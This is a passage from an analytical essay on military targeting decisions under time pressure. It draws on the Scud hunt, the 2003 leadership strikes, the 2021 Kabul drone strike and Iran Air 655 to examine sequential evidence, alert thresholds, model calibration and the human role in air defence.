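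This multiplication works only if the looks are independent, meaning that a mistake in one does not make the same mistake more likely in the next. If the reviewer plays the same dark video three times, the second and third viewings add almost no information. The same may be true of three analysts who watch it together, or of three drones with the same kind of camera. The log would show three confirmations and a confidence of 98.5 per cent, but the real chance that the vehicle is a launcher would still be about 80 per cent. On the figures in the table, after ten extra minutes of checking, the reviewer would order a strike worth −1.20 in the belief that it was worth 0.83.

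### The search for Scud launchers, 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, many of them from vehicles that could hide between launches. *Weapons*, a page by the American television documentary series *Frontline*, gives a US Air Force count of 40 missiles fired at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia. Delay was dangerous because a launcher that got away could fire again.

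Some of the delay came from the coalition's own priorities, and an order could have started the search for mobile launchers sooner. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, commanders dealt first with Iraq's air defences, combat aircraft and airfields, and turned to the launchers only four days into the campaign. Senior officers later admitted that they had underestimated the political effect of even a few inaccurate missiles.

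It is much less clear that faster reactions would have destroyed many launchers. The best evidence is an extract, reprinted by Frontline, from the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned after the war. On 42 occasions, the crews of strike aircraft already in the air saw a Scud launch with their own eyes. They did not have to wait for a headquarters to pass on the detection, so that delay was close to zero. Yet in only eight of those cases could a crew pick out the target well enough to release a weapon. More than 80 per cent of the launches took place at night, some were a long way off, and the aircraft's sensors could rarely find a vehicle the size of a launcher before it reached its hiding place.

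In the strikes they did carry out, aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The survey could not confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any. It concluded that most of the objects they hit, and perhaps all, were decoys, tanker lorries with the same heat and radar signatures as a launcher, or other objects that resembled launchers. The Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, a later paper on veterans' exposure to missile fuel, repeats this conclusion. The aircrews had most likely misidentified what they hit. Circling for longer over a tanker would not have exposed the mistake, because the same sensors would have detected the same signature.

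"Impossible to confirm" does not mean "none", and the search may have achieved something without destroying launchers. Iraq fired an average of 14.7 modified Scuds a week, fewer than in its 1988 missile campaign against Iran, and the rate generally declined during the war. One possible reason is that launch crews who expected aircraft overhead spent more time hiding, though the launch figures alone can't establish this. Information from before the war would probably have helped the search most. According to the survey, the coalition had not identified the surveyed launch sites and hiding places by 17 January 1991, when the air campaign began. With a list of those sites, aircrews would have had less ground to search, and a vehicle's presence at one would have given them a different kind of evidence from its heat signature.

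### Strikes on Iraqi leaders, 2003

Twelve years later, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces could react much faster. They launched 50 rapidly planned air strikes on Iraqi leaders. *Conduct of the Air War*, part of a report by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, found that none of the strikes killed its intended target. The report was based on a month of investigation in Iraq and interviews with American officials. The investigators studied four of the strikes closely and found that these had killed 42 civilians.

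| Strike | Intended target | Civilians killed | Later news of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Dura farm, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | 1 | A television interview days later |
| Al-Tuwaisi, Basra | General Ali Hassan al-Majid | 17 | Capture in August 2003 |
| Al-Mansur, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | About 18 | Still at large in mid-November 2003 |
| Al-Karrada, Baghdad | Watban, Saddam's half-brother | 6 | Capture about a week later |

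Officials praised the strike on al-Mansur for its speed. On 7 April, American intelligence had indications that Saddam Hussein was meeting others in a house there, and 45 minutes later a B-1B bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on it. The flight took about 12 of those minutes, which left about 33 for interpreting the report, preparing the mission and getting a decision from the chain of command.

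The location reportedly came from an intercepted satellite phone call. The manufacturer said the phone's position was accurate to within a radius of 100 metres, whereas half of the bombs of this type should land within 13 metres of the aim point. The first circle covers about 60 times the area of the second. Danskine had warned in 2001 that more precise weapons would need equally precise means of locating targets, but the leadership strikes aimed a precise weapon at a rough position. The phone signal also could not show who was holding the phone. A human informant, apparently an independent source, reportedly confirmed the meeting but was also wrong.

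Slate, an online magazine that covered the findings, blamed the intelligence and said the bombs landed exactly where crews had aimed them. That is mostly fair, though Human Rights Watch found signs that in Basra a first bomb missed by a few hundred metres before a second hit the building.

Haste caused problems at a different stage, the collateral damage estimate. American staff normally prepare this computer-assisted forecast of harm to civilians before a strike, and it influences the choice of weapon, fuse, angle and time of day. For planned targets they had done this months in advance, and the investigators thought it had worked well. An anonymous Defense Department official told them that the estimate for al-Mansur was inadequate because there was so little time. The comparison between planned and hurried strikes is imperfect, because many of the hurried strikes also hit crowded districts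 and relied on weak intelligence. Still, more time could have produced a better estimate of who lived around the house, although another hour of listening to the same phone would not have revealed who was inside.

The 50 strikes were also a sequence of observations about the method itself, so Wald's reasoning applies to them too. Suppose a commander had believed that each strike had an independent one-in-five chance of killing its target. The chance of 14 failures in a row would be about 4 per cent, and the chance of 50 would be about 1 in 70,000. By about the fourteenth strike, the commander should have begun to doubt the method, but the staff first had to learn that the strikes were failing. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that damage assessment was "broken" and could not keep up with the fighting. After al-Mansur, a general on the Joint Staff described what the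 assessors had as essentially "a hole in the ground". The force could attack a new address within the hour but took much longer to find out whether the last attack had worked.

Human Rights Watch criticized leadership strikes in earlier wars but excluded attacks by armed Predators, reasoning that a drone lets people see the target during the strike. Eighteen years later, an American team watched its target by drone for about eight hours and still killed the wrong people.

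### The Kabul strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla. The team directing the strike believed the car carried a bomb for ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), which summarizes the official inquiry into the civilian casualties, states that the strike killed three men and seven children and that the car posed no risk to American forces.

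General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said at a press briefing that this "was not a rushed strike" (U.S. Central Command, 2021). The team had as many as six drones over the suspect compound that morning, and in the previous 36 hours it had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. A white Corolla was a recurring detail. The first two columns below follow McKenzie's account, and the third adds an innocent explanation that would have looked much the same from the air.

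| Local time | What the team observed | What else it could have been |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | The car stops at a compound linked to ISIS-K, and the men in it receive a bag | An errand on the way to work |
| 9:05 to 9:35 | It picks up another man with a bag and drives to a building | A shared ride to the office |
| 11:19 | The men unload bags and jugs at the building | A delivery |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men load the car with what the team takes to be explosives | Supplies to take home |
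| 16:11 to 16:39 | The car drops off its passengers at separate places | A shared ride home |
| 16:51 | It backs into a compound about three kilometres from the airport | Parking at the end of the day |

In Wald's terms, most of these observations should have barely changed the odds, because an ordinary working day would produce them about as often as a bomb plot would. Six drones could record each stop from several angles without making it any more incriminating. The building where the men spent much of the day included the office of an aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International, which McKenzie prefaced with "which we now know". Finding out who used that building would have provided a different kind of evidence from more video of the car, and could have changed the decision.

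The team did have some grounds for suspicion. ISIS-K fired rockets at the airfield from the first compound less than 24 hours after the strike, so the intelligence about that address was apparently good. At about the time the men were unloading the car, a report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force Inspector General, who led the inquiry, told reporters that the mistake was to connect these reports to this car. He also described confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. People in the team noticed that one of the bags was a computer bag because the bomber at the airport had used one three days earlier. Each stop then looked suspicious partly because of the ones before it, so observations that seemed separate were not independent.

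McKenzie also told reporters that the team had acted under "extreme time pressure" and could not study the pattern of life, meaning the normal movements of people around a target over days. This is compatible with his claim that nobody rushed, because the team had watched the car for about eight hours. But the decision was fast for the people in the final compound, where the team watched the car for two minutes, from 16:51 until the missile struck at 16:53. The team had those two minutes to look for children there, and it reported only two adult men. Said found that careful study of the video from two minutes before the launch showed signs of a child, though he added that he was viewing it without the pressure of the moment.

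The deadline also depended on the identification. The team feared that the car could reach the airport within moments, and it fired while the car was stationary because it thought this would reduce the danger to civilians. But the deadline was real only if the car held a bomb; otherwise, the team could have kept watching without endangering the airport. An attack there three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, so a mistaken decision to wait could have been terrible too. Still, the urgency came from the same belief that needed checking, so it was not further evidence for that belief.

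The belief also affected the first assessment of the strike. The team saw a fireball much larger than the missile should have caused and took it as a sign of explosives in the car. Later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Central Command acknowledged possible civilian casualties within about six hours, yet senior officers kept defending the strike for days.

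Said's inquiry found no violation of law. It recommended better sharing of information during a mission, because the staff operating the drones could add context for the strike team only through a secure chat. It also recommended procedures against confirmation bias and a review of how teams check for civilians. The full report is classified, so outsiders have to judge how much each failure contributed from the summary and Said's briefing.

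A team could use the idea behind Wald's lower limit to guard against confirmation bias. Before following a car, it could write down which observations would lead it to drop the car, and ask someone outside the team to look for them. The list could reasonably include a long stop at an aid organisation's office. Dropping the car would also have freed drones for other suspects, since McKenzie said the team lacked the resources to follow anyone else as closely that day.

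## Setting the threshold for an alert

Intelligence reports led the Kabul team to the white Corolla, but when software does the searching, the threshold determines which objects a person looks at. If the unit in the truck example had set the threshold at 0.90 instead of 0.80, the analyst would not have received an alert, and no log would have recorded a decision to ignore the truck.

### Two overlapping distributions

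Engineers and psychologists analyse such choices with signal detection theory, which grew out of research on how people notice faint sights and sounds. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on sustained attention, describes its simplest form. The evidence about each object is a single value on a scale. Objects with a signal and objects without one fall in different but overlapping ranges. The observer picks a point and answers "present" for everything above it.

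Suppose a model scores vehicles by how closely they resemble a missile launcher. Harmless vehicles score 0.40 on average and launchers 0.60. The scores in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The curves overlap because a lorry carrying pipes can look like a launcher, and a launcher under a net can look like a hedge. A launcher that scores above the alert threshold is a hit, and one that scores below it is a miss. A harmless vehicle that scores above the threshold is a false alarm, and one that scores below it is a correct rejection.

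| Threshold | Launchers that raise an alert | Harmless vehicles that raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 50% | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 finds another 34 launchers in every hundred but multiplies the false alarms by seven. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. Changing the threshold only moves the unit along this curve. A better camera or model produces a higher curve because it separates the scores of launchers from those of other objects more clearly. If a supplier says an update halved the false alarms, a tester should ask what happened to the hit rate, because raising the threshold can halve false alarms without any improvement to the camera or model.

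The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). Here it is 2. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives a formula for calculating it from observed results: d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Both d′ and the plain hit rate are called "sensitivity", so it helps to check which one a supplier means.

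### The cost of each error

The best point on the curve depends on how common threats are and on what each error costs. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* uses the example of someone who looks out of the window before choosing whether to cycle or drive to work. Driving on a dry day and cycling into the rain are both mistakes, but they need not be equally bad. An alert is worth raising when

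p(score | threat) / p(score | harmless) > [(1 − π) / π] × [C_FA / C_miss]

Here π is the base rate, the share of all objects that are threats. C_FA and C_miss are the costs of a false alarm and a miss, each relative to the correct decision for that object. The left side is the likelihood ratio, which Wald's inspector multiplied after each observation. If one object in 1,000 is a threat and the two errors cost the same, the score must be 999 times as probable for a threat as for a harmless object to justify an alert. If a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm at that base rate, the right side equals 1, and the best threshold is where the two bell curves cross.

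In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, says people expect American forces to tolerate more errors at sea in a war with China than in a city. The argument is that civilian ships would have had time to leave the area. An object there would be more likely to be hostile, which raises π, and a mistake would be less likely to kill civilians, which lowers C_FA. Both changes to the right side favour a lower threshold. But a fishing boat whose crew never received the warning would face the same low threshold as a warship.

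The harm from an error also differs between the things that one camera can detect. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, describes a drone strike that was about to go ahead when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him, while Maven took less than a second when the team later ran it on the same video. One video chosen afterwards is weak evidence of general performance, and the review gives no count of false alarms. Still, missing a shepherd may kill him, while a false alarm may only delay the strike, so a unit should use a much lower threshold for people near a target than for the target itself.

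### One hundred threats among 100,000 objects

Suppose software scans 100,000 objects, of which 100 are threats, and the unit can choose between a loose and a strict threshold. The loose one has a 99 per cent hit rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The strict one has rates of 90 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Each alert takes a person two minutes to review.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
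|---|---|---|
| Threats that raise an alert | 99 | 90 |
| Threats missed | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | 999 | about 100 |
| Total alerts | 1,098 | about 190 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 47% |
| Review time | 37 hours | 6 hours |

Even at the loose setting, the detector is excellent, with a d′ of more than 4. Yet ten out of eleven alerts are false, because there are 999 harmless objects for every threat. A supplier who tested the loose setting on pictures half of which showed threats could truthfully claim that 99 per cent of alerts were real, but that figure would be badly misleading about performance in the field.

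Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. At the strict setting, the software labels 99.89 per cent of the objects correctly, but it would label 99.90 per cent correctly if it never raised an alert.

Moving from the loose setting to the strict one removes about 900 false alarms and adds nine misses. If only misses and false alarms matter, the loose setting is better when one miss is worse than about 100 false alarms. Missing a missile launcher could easily be that much worse if a false alarm takes two minutes of an analyst's time.

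But the threshold also affects the delay. Suppose all the alerts arrive at once after a satellite pass, one person reviews them in random order, and threats stay in place for 30 minutes on average, as in the earlier model of waiting. At the loose setting, the reviewer will get to only about one threat before it leaves, compared with about seven at the strict setting. With ten reviewers, the numbers are 13 and 49. The software finds more threats at the loose setting, but people confirm fewer of them in time until there are nearly 300 reviewers.

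A false alarm can also do much more harm than wasting two minutes. If reviewers wrongly approve 2 per cent of the false alarms, the loose setting leads to about 20 wrong approvals and the strict setting leads to two. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, cites an officer who described agreeing with the software's detections as "Accept. Accept. Accept." When a reviewer works like that, C_FA is close to the cost of attacking the wrong object, and the threshold the unit chose for selecting objects to review in effect determines which objects it strikes.

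### What a score of 0.9 means

A model is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. To test this, a team runs the model on cases with known answers, groups the labels by score and compares each group's average score with its share of correct labels. The next table gives invented results for 1,600 labels.

| Average score in the group | Number of labels | Correct labels | Share correct |
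|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 400 | 248 | 62% |
| 0.75 | 400 | 272 | 68% |
| 0.85 | 400 | 292 | 73% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 312 | 78% |

This model's scores are useful for ranking cases because higher scores are more often right, but the model is overconfident. The average gap between its scores and how often they are right, known as the expected calibration error, is about 10 percentage points. The team could correct the display by showing 78 per cent whenever the model gives a score of 0.95. With 400 cases in a group, that figure is accurate to within about four percentage points, but a test with 20 launchers would be too small to support such a correction.

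The test cases must also include objects below the threshold, which nobody reviews in normal operation. At the strict setting above, the ten missed threats are among about 99,800 such objects, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably include none of them. A unit can learn more by parking some of its own vehicles in the search area and counting how many the software finds.

Calibration can fail when the base rate changes, even if the pictures look the same. Suppose a developer calibrates a launcher detector on a collection in which half the pictures show launchers. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. In a region where one object in 1,000 is a launcher, the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 999, a probability of less than 1 per cent. A team that knows the new base rate can correct for this, but in a war people are often still trying to find out the base rate.

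A change in the pictures themselves, which researchers call distribution shift, is harder to correct for. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a 2021 example from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. An experimental program performed well with data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson, who blamed the training data, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence stayed at 90 per cent.

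Simpson didn't say how many test cases there were. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it's unclear which change caused the errors. But his account shows why a stricter threshold may not help. If wrong answers have scores around 0.9, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes few of them.

New terrain and weather have similar effects. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow ground. In Ukraine, the software made mistakes because of snow and because some Russian tanks had their turrets blown off. Manson told Bateman that American staff responded by gathering new satellite images and having the models retrained overnight. That is sensible when images are available, but training one model can take 10,000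 accurately labelled images. The retrained model also needs a calibration test before anyone can know what its scores mean.

An enemy may also deliberately change what the sensors detect. A good decoy gets a high score because it has the features the model learned to look for. Raising the threshold may then make matters worse by removing real launchers hidden under camouflage nets and keeping decoys that stand in the open. A sudden fall in alerts is also ambiguous, because the enemy may have left or may be using better nets.

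### Published accuracy in the field

Project Maven's first models went to Somalia in 2017. Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so the boxes it drew around objects flickered as it detected an object in one frame and lost it in the next. It also picked up "everything", and analysts soon stopped using it. They started using it again after a specialist helped them adjust it.

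Accounts of Project Maven's early accuracy seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a figure of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began. Kraus reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Both could be true if they measure different things. For example, if a model finds 80 of 100 real objects and also makes 100 false detections, it has found 80 per cent of the objects, but about 56 per cent of its detections are wrong.

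In the best-known comparison with people, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These are Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats. They don't include a false-alarm rate, so they can't be plotted as points on an ROC curve, and the software they describe is now at least two years old.

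Manson's book also reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. At that rate, a strip of front 50 kilometres long and 20 deep would have 10,000 false detections, which would take 333 hours to review at two minutes each. The number of correct detections in the same area and the threshold are both missing, so nobody can tell from this figure whether a stricter threshold would have helped.

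The software has probably improved since. Manson cautions in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that an early case does not represent today's models. But no comparable official figure for the models in use in 2026 appears to be public. CSIS describes how people validate Maven's labels, but not how often they have to correct them. The 70 per cent detection rate that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims is more recent, but it also lacks a false-alarm rate.

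Recognition on board drones seems to work less well. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half" of targets because of camouflage. This is a manufacturer's estimate, though it reflects poorly on his own industry. He thinks the technique works better in large offensives against targets in the open. Manson says that automatic recognition has not succeeded on the American drones she investigated. In a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025, the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She attributes part of the failure to late deliveries and the difficulty of installing models on many types of drone.

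Even a perfect detection score would not show whether the right people were attacked. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. In a test of vehicle detection, Maven's result would count as correct because there was a vehicle. Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. The lack of evidence doesn't show that Maven made targeting worse, but counting the vehicles it found could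 not settle the question.

### Tiers, abstention and a second sensor

A unit that uses a single threshold handles a score of 0.81 the same way as a score of 0.99. With tiered alerts, the unit sets two or more thresholds and handles each band of scores differently. In the example of 100,000 objects, the roughly 190 alerts above the strict threshold contain 90 threats, or one for every four minutes of review, and could go to a reviewer at once. Another 908 alerts lie between the loose and strict thresholds and contain nine threats, or one for every three hours and twenty minutes of review. The unit could send a drone for another picture of these objects, or review them when the queue is empty.

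Tiers solve most of the delay problem, because reviewers can start with the upper tier instead of working through hundreds of weak alerts to reach a strong one. But on a busy day, nobody may open the lower tier. The unit would then miss the nine threats, even though its records showed that the software had found them. A tired officer may also mistake a red box on the screen, which only means a high score, for a confirmed target.

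Abstention means that the software returns "unknown" instead of its best guess. Software can also abstain partially by using a broader label, as Microsoft's did in an early version of its Maven work, Manson told Democracy Now!. Some objects covered only three pixels, so the company decided that detailed categories were too hard and kept just two, people and vehicles. That was more honest than guessing, but the project was meant to tell men, women and children apart, and the label "person" doesn't distinguish them.

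Abstaining only when the score is low would not have worked in Simpson's example, where the wrong answers came with high scores, so it is safer to add conditions that don't depend on the score. If testers have tried a model only on pictures taken at a slant in clear weather, the software can return "unknown" for any picture taken from overhead or through cloud. A supplier should also report how often its software abstains, because a model that answers only the easiest tenth of cases may be 99 per cent accurate but almost useless. The screen must also distinguish "unknown" from "no threat", or the operator will take an abstention as a sign that there is no threat and may miss a real one.

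Another option is to raise an alert only when two different sensors agree. Suppose a camera and a radar each have a 99 per cent hit rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and that their errors are independent. Both will detect 98 of the 100 threats, and both will wrongly flag only ten of the 99,900 harmless objects. The system will then raise 108 alerts, 91 per cent of them real, and reviewing them will take less than four hours. This rule misses fewer threats and raises fewer false alarms than the strict threshold.

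Those results depend heavily on the sensors' errors being independent. If one in ten of the objects that fool the camera also fools the radar, there will be 100 false alarms instead of ten, and half the alerts will be false. As with repeated looks at one vehicle, independence fails when the same cause misleads both sensors. Fog can mislead two cameras, and tanker lorries misled both heat and radar sensors in 1991. Two models trained on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes, so the second adds less evidence, and less still if both run on the same image. A radar operator who already knows that the camera has found a launcher may interpret a doubtful echo as a launcher. To measure the dependence, testers need to record how often both sensors are wrong about the same object, because separate error rates don't show this.

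Requiring two sensors to agree also takes time if the second has to travel, and it misses threats that only one can detect. Checking against a different kind of information may be quicker. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes an automatic comparison of targets with public maps that would flag anomalies for a person to examine. Maps can be outdated or wrong, but fog and camera angle don't cause their errors, as they can with sensors.

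### Who should set the threshold

Engineers can measure how many misses and false alarms a threshold produces, but they have no special authority to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one launcher, or how many missed launchers are acceptable to avoid killing one farmer. Those decisions belong to someone who must answer for both kinds of error. In a headquarters that is the commander, with legal advice, and in a school it is the head or the governing board, not the company that sells the cameras. An analyst with an overflowing queue has a reason to raise the threshold, and an officer whose superiors count only missed threats has a reason to lower it. A police force makes the same kind of judgment when it sends patrols to every alert from a gunshot detector, and so did the officers who accepted a reported error rate of about 10 per cent from Lavender, an Israeli system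 that marked people as suspected militants.

The owner needs error rates from someone who doesn't profit when they are low. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes a contract under which the satellite company Maxar sells automatic detections to the US agency that analyses satellite imagery. Another firm, Enabled Intelligence, validates the models. A separate tester is an improvement, but this one works with the seller, and the announcement includes no error rates. The agency would be in a stronger position if it also tested the models itself on images that neither company had seen.

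Someone also has to find out which approved alerts were wrong. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that the Pentagon cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one in early 2026. With only one person investigating thousands of strikes, the command will learn about few of its false alarms, and its estimate of C_FA will probably be too low.

Operators still need some freedom to react to fog or a flood of alerts without waiting for a general. The owner can give them a range, such as 0.70 to 0.85, and require a record of each change. An entry for the truck's sector might look like this:

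| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | From 0.80 to 0.70 at 05:40, for drone video north of the river |
| Person responsible | The watch officer, within the commander's limits |
| Reason | Fog; the software found six of ten friendly test vehicles, down from nine |
| Expected effect | Forty alerts an hour instead of twelve |
| Staffing | A second reviewer from 05:40, since one person can handle only thirty an hour |
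| Model | Version number and date of the last calibration test |
| Expiry | 12:00, or when the fog lifts |

Reviewers should see the entry as well, because a change of threshold alters how much an alert is worth. On the figures in the 100,000-object example, a reviewer who moves from the strict setting to the loose one without knowing it will still expect about half of the alerts to be real, when only one in eleven is. (The share of real threats also affects how people set their own internal threshold, as *You shall not pass* found with checkers of fake identity documents.)

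A new version of the model needs a log entry even if the threshold stays at 0.80. Overnight retraining can shift all the scores, so a truck that scored 0.87 on Monday might score 0.76 on Tuesday and raise no alert. The unit should also keep a sample of scores and images from below the threshold, because an investigator with only the alerts could count the false alarms but not the misses.

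## Choosing the human role for the time available

When fog more than tripled the alerts, the watch officer could call in a second reviewer, but a ship's crew can't do that with a missile twenty seconds away. In air and missile defence, a person can approve each shot, hold a veto over it, or authorise the system in advance to fire. The choice depends on how long a person needs to decide, how much time is available, and what should happen if the person doesn't decide in time.

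### The usable window

A person has less time to respond than the missile takes to arrive, because the software needs some of that time to form a track and the interceptor needs some to reach the missile. In the time left, the person must notice the alert, understand it, decide and act.

Suppose the software takes 5 seconds and the interceptor takes 20. An operator usually needs 50 seconds: 5 to notice the alert, 30 to work out what the object is, 10 to decide and 5 to give the command. One case in ten takes more than 80 seconds because the evidence conflicts.

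| Warning before impact | Usable window | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 275 seconds | Finish nearly every case and ask for a second check |
| 90 seconds | 65 seconds | Finish a usual case but not a slow one |
| 40 seconds | 15 seconds | Notice the alert and start reading |

Requiring an operator's approval works with five minutes' warning, but with 40 seconds, the missile would hit before the operator had approved a shot. Giving the operator a veto instead usually saves little time, because understanding an object well enough to veto a shot sensibly takes about as long as understanding it well enough to approve one. A veto can be quicker if the operator has only one thing to check, such as whether a friendly aircraft is due on that route. In a 15-second window, an operator with a veto would usually not have time to make a sensible decision before the system fired.

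With 90 seconds' warning, the main difference between approval and a veto is what happens in the slow cases. As with a strike on a possible launcher, the odds of a real threat must exceed a ratio of harms. When time runs out, firing is the better default if

p / (1 − p) > F / M

Here *F* is the harm of shooting down something harmless, *M* is the harm if a threat gets through, and *p* is the chance that the object is a threat in the cases that the operator couldn't finish. Under a veto, the system fires in those cases. Operators take longest when the evidence conflicts, so *p* is probably lower than it would be for alerts in general.

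With 40 seconds' warning, the realistic option is for a person to decide, before any object appears, that the system may engage objects of a stated kind in a stated area and period. A person still makes the decision, but without seeing the object.

### A time budget for air defence

Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) worked out such a budget in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School. They divided the kill chain into 17 steps, from collecting data to authorising a second shot, and took missile speeds and radar ranges from open sources. The last two columns below show how much time each scenario allows if all the steps get an equal share.

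| Threat and sensor | Total time | Time per step | Time to list options, rank the target and choose an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WZ-8 drone, long-range early-warning radar | 58.65 min | 3.45 min | about 10 min |
| DF-21D missile, the same kind of radar | 9.72 min | 34 s | 1.7 min |
| DF-17 hypersonic missile, ship's radar | 1.51 min | 5 s | 16 s |

For the middle scenario, the team involved people more in the steps where an error would be more dangerous. Seven steps ran automatically, and in five the software acted and then informed the operator. In three, the software could act only if the operator accepted its proposal. For the last two, checking how close friendly forces were and choosing the attack, the software offered options and a person chose. This arrangement took longer than 9.72 minutes, and the team concluded that a successful defence would probably require more automation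 and more tolerance of risk.

That conclusion depends heavily on an assumption about how long people take. The team divided the 58.65 minutes of the slowest scenario by 17 and treated the result as the time a person needs for a step, without timing anyone making these decisions. By the team's figures, the 12 most automated steps take about 4.9 minutes, which leaves nearly a minute for each of the other five. A trained officer may be able to check the position of friendly forces in a minute. Jones and colleagues listed the timing of human decisions as future work, and until somebody measures it, the middle scenario doesn't show that people are too slow. The 90-second scenario is more convincing, because a person would have little time even if every other step were instant.

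The model also favours the defence in some ways, because it includes only one threat, which the radar always detects and the interceptor always hits. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, lists the number of simultaneous threats among the factors that determine how long each step can take, along with the threat's speed, the sensor's range and the geometry of the engagement. A captain who is fighting two battles at once may have only a small part of the available time for each.

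### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, only partly supports the account, often given by writers on automation, that the crew overrode a correct system.

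The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used, and the ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. He had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes 40 seconds, but spent most of that time directing a gun battle with Iranian small boats. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, thought the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

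| | What the ship's system recorded | What members of the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude just before firing | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | Descending; several later recalled about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Up to 450 knots |
| Transponder reply | A code type that any aircraft may use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Type of aircraft | None, since Aegis could not identify types | An F-14 fighter |

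The popular account is right about altitude. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Rogers relied instead on his air-warfare officer, who passed on shouted reports of a descent without looking at the altitude readout on his own console. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who are sure of what is happening distort the data to fit that belief.

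On the Vincennes, Aegis tracked the aircraft but made no recommendation, so the crew had none to reject. People had to decide what the aircraft was, and an operator labeled it "F-14" on the large screen after a colleague reported the military code.

The equipment also contributed to that mistake. The colleague had selected the airliner as it left the airport, but the zone from which his receiver picked up transponder replies didn't move with the aircraft. It stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft parked there could have sent the reply. The false identification began with this confusing display. The large screen also couldn't show altitude in real time. Rogers's console readout could, but he routinely relied on operators who were better trained to read theirs. The crew had correct altitude data but misreported it.

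Following procedure, an operator also gave the airliner the default classification, "unknown, assumed enemy", as it crossed the coast. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, since nothing had proved the aircraft harmless. The airliner's failure to answer the ship's radio warnings was weak evidence of hostility. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the distress frequency.

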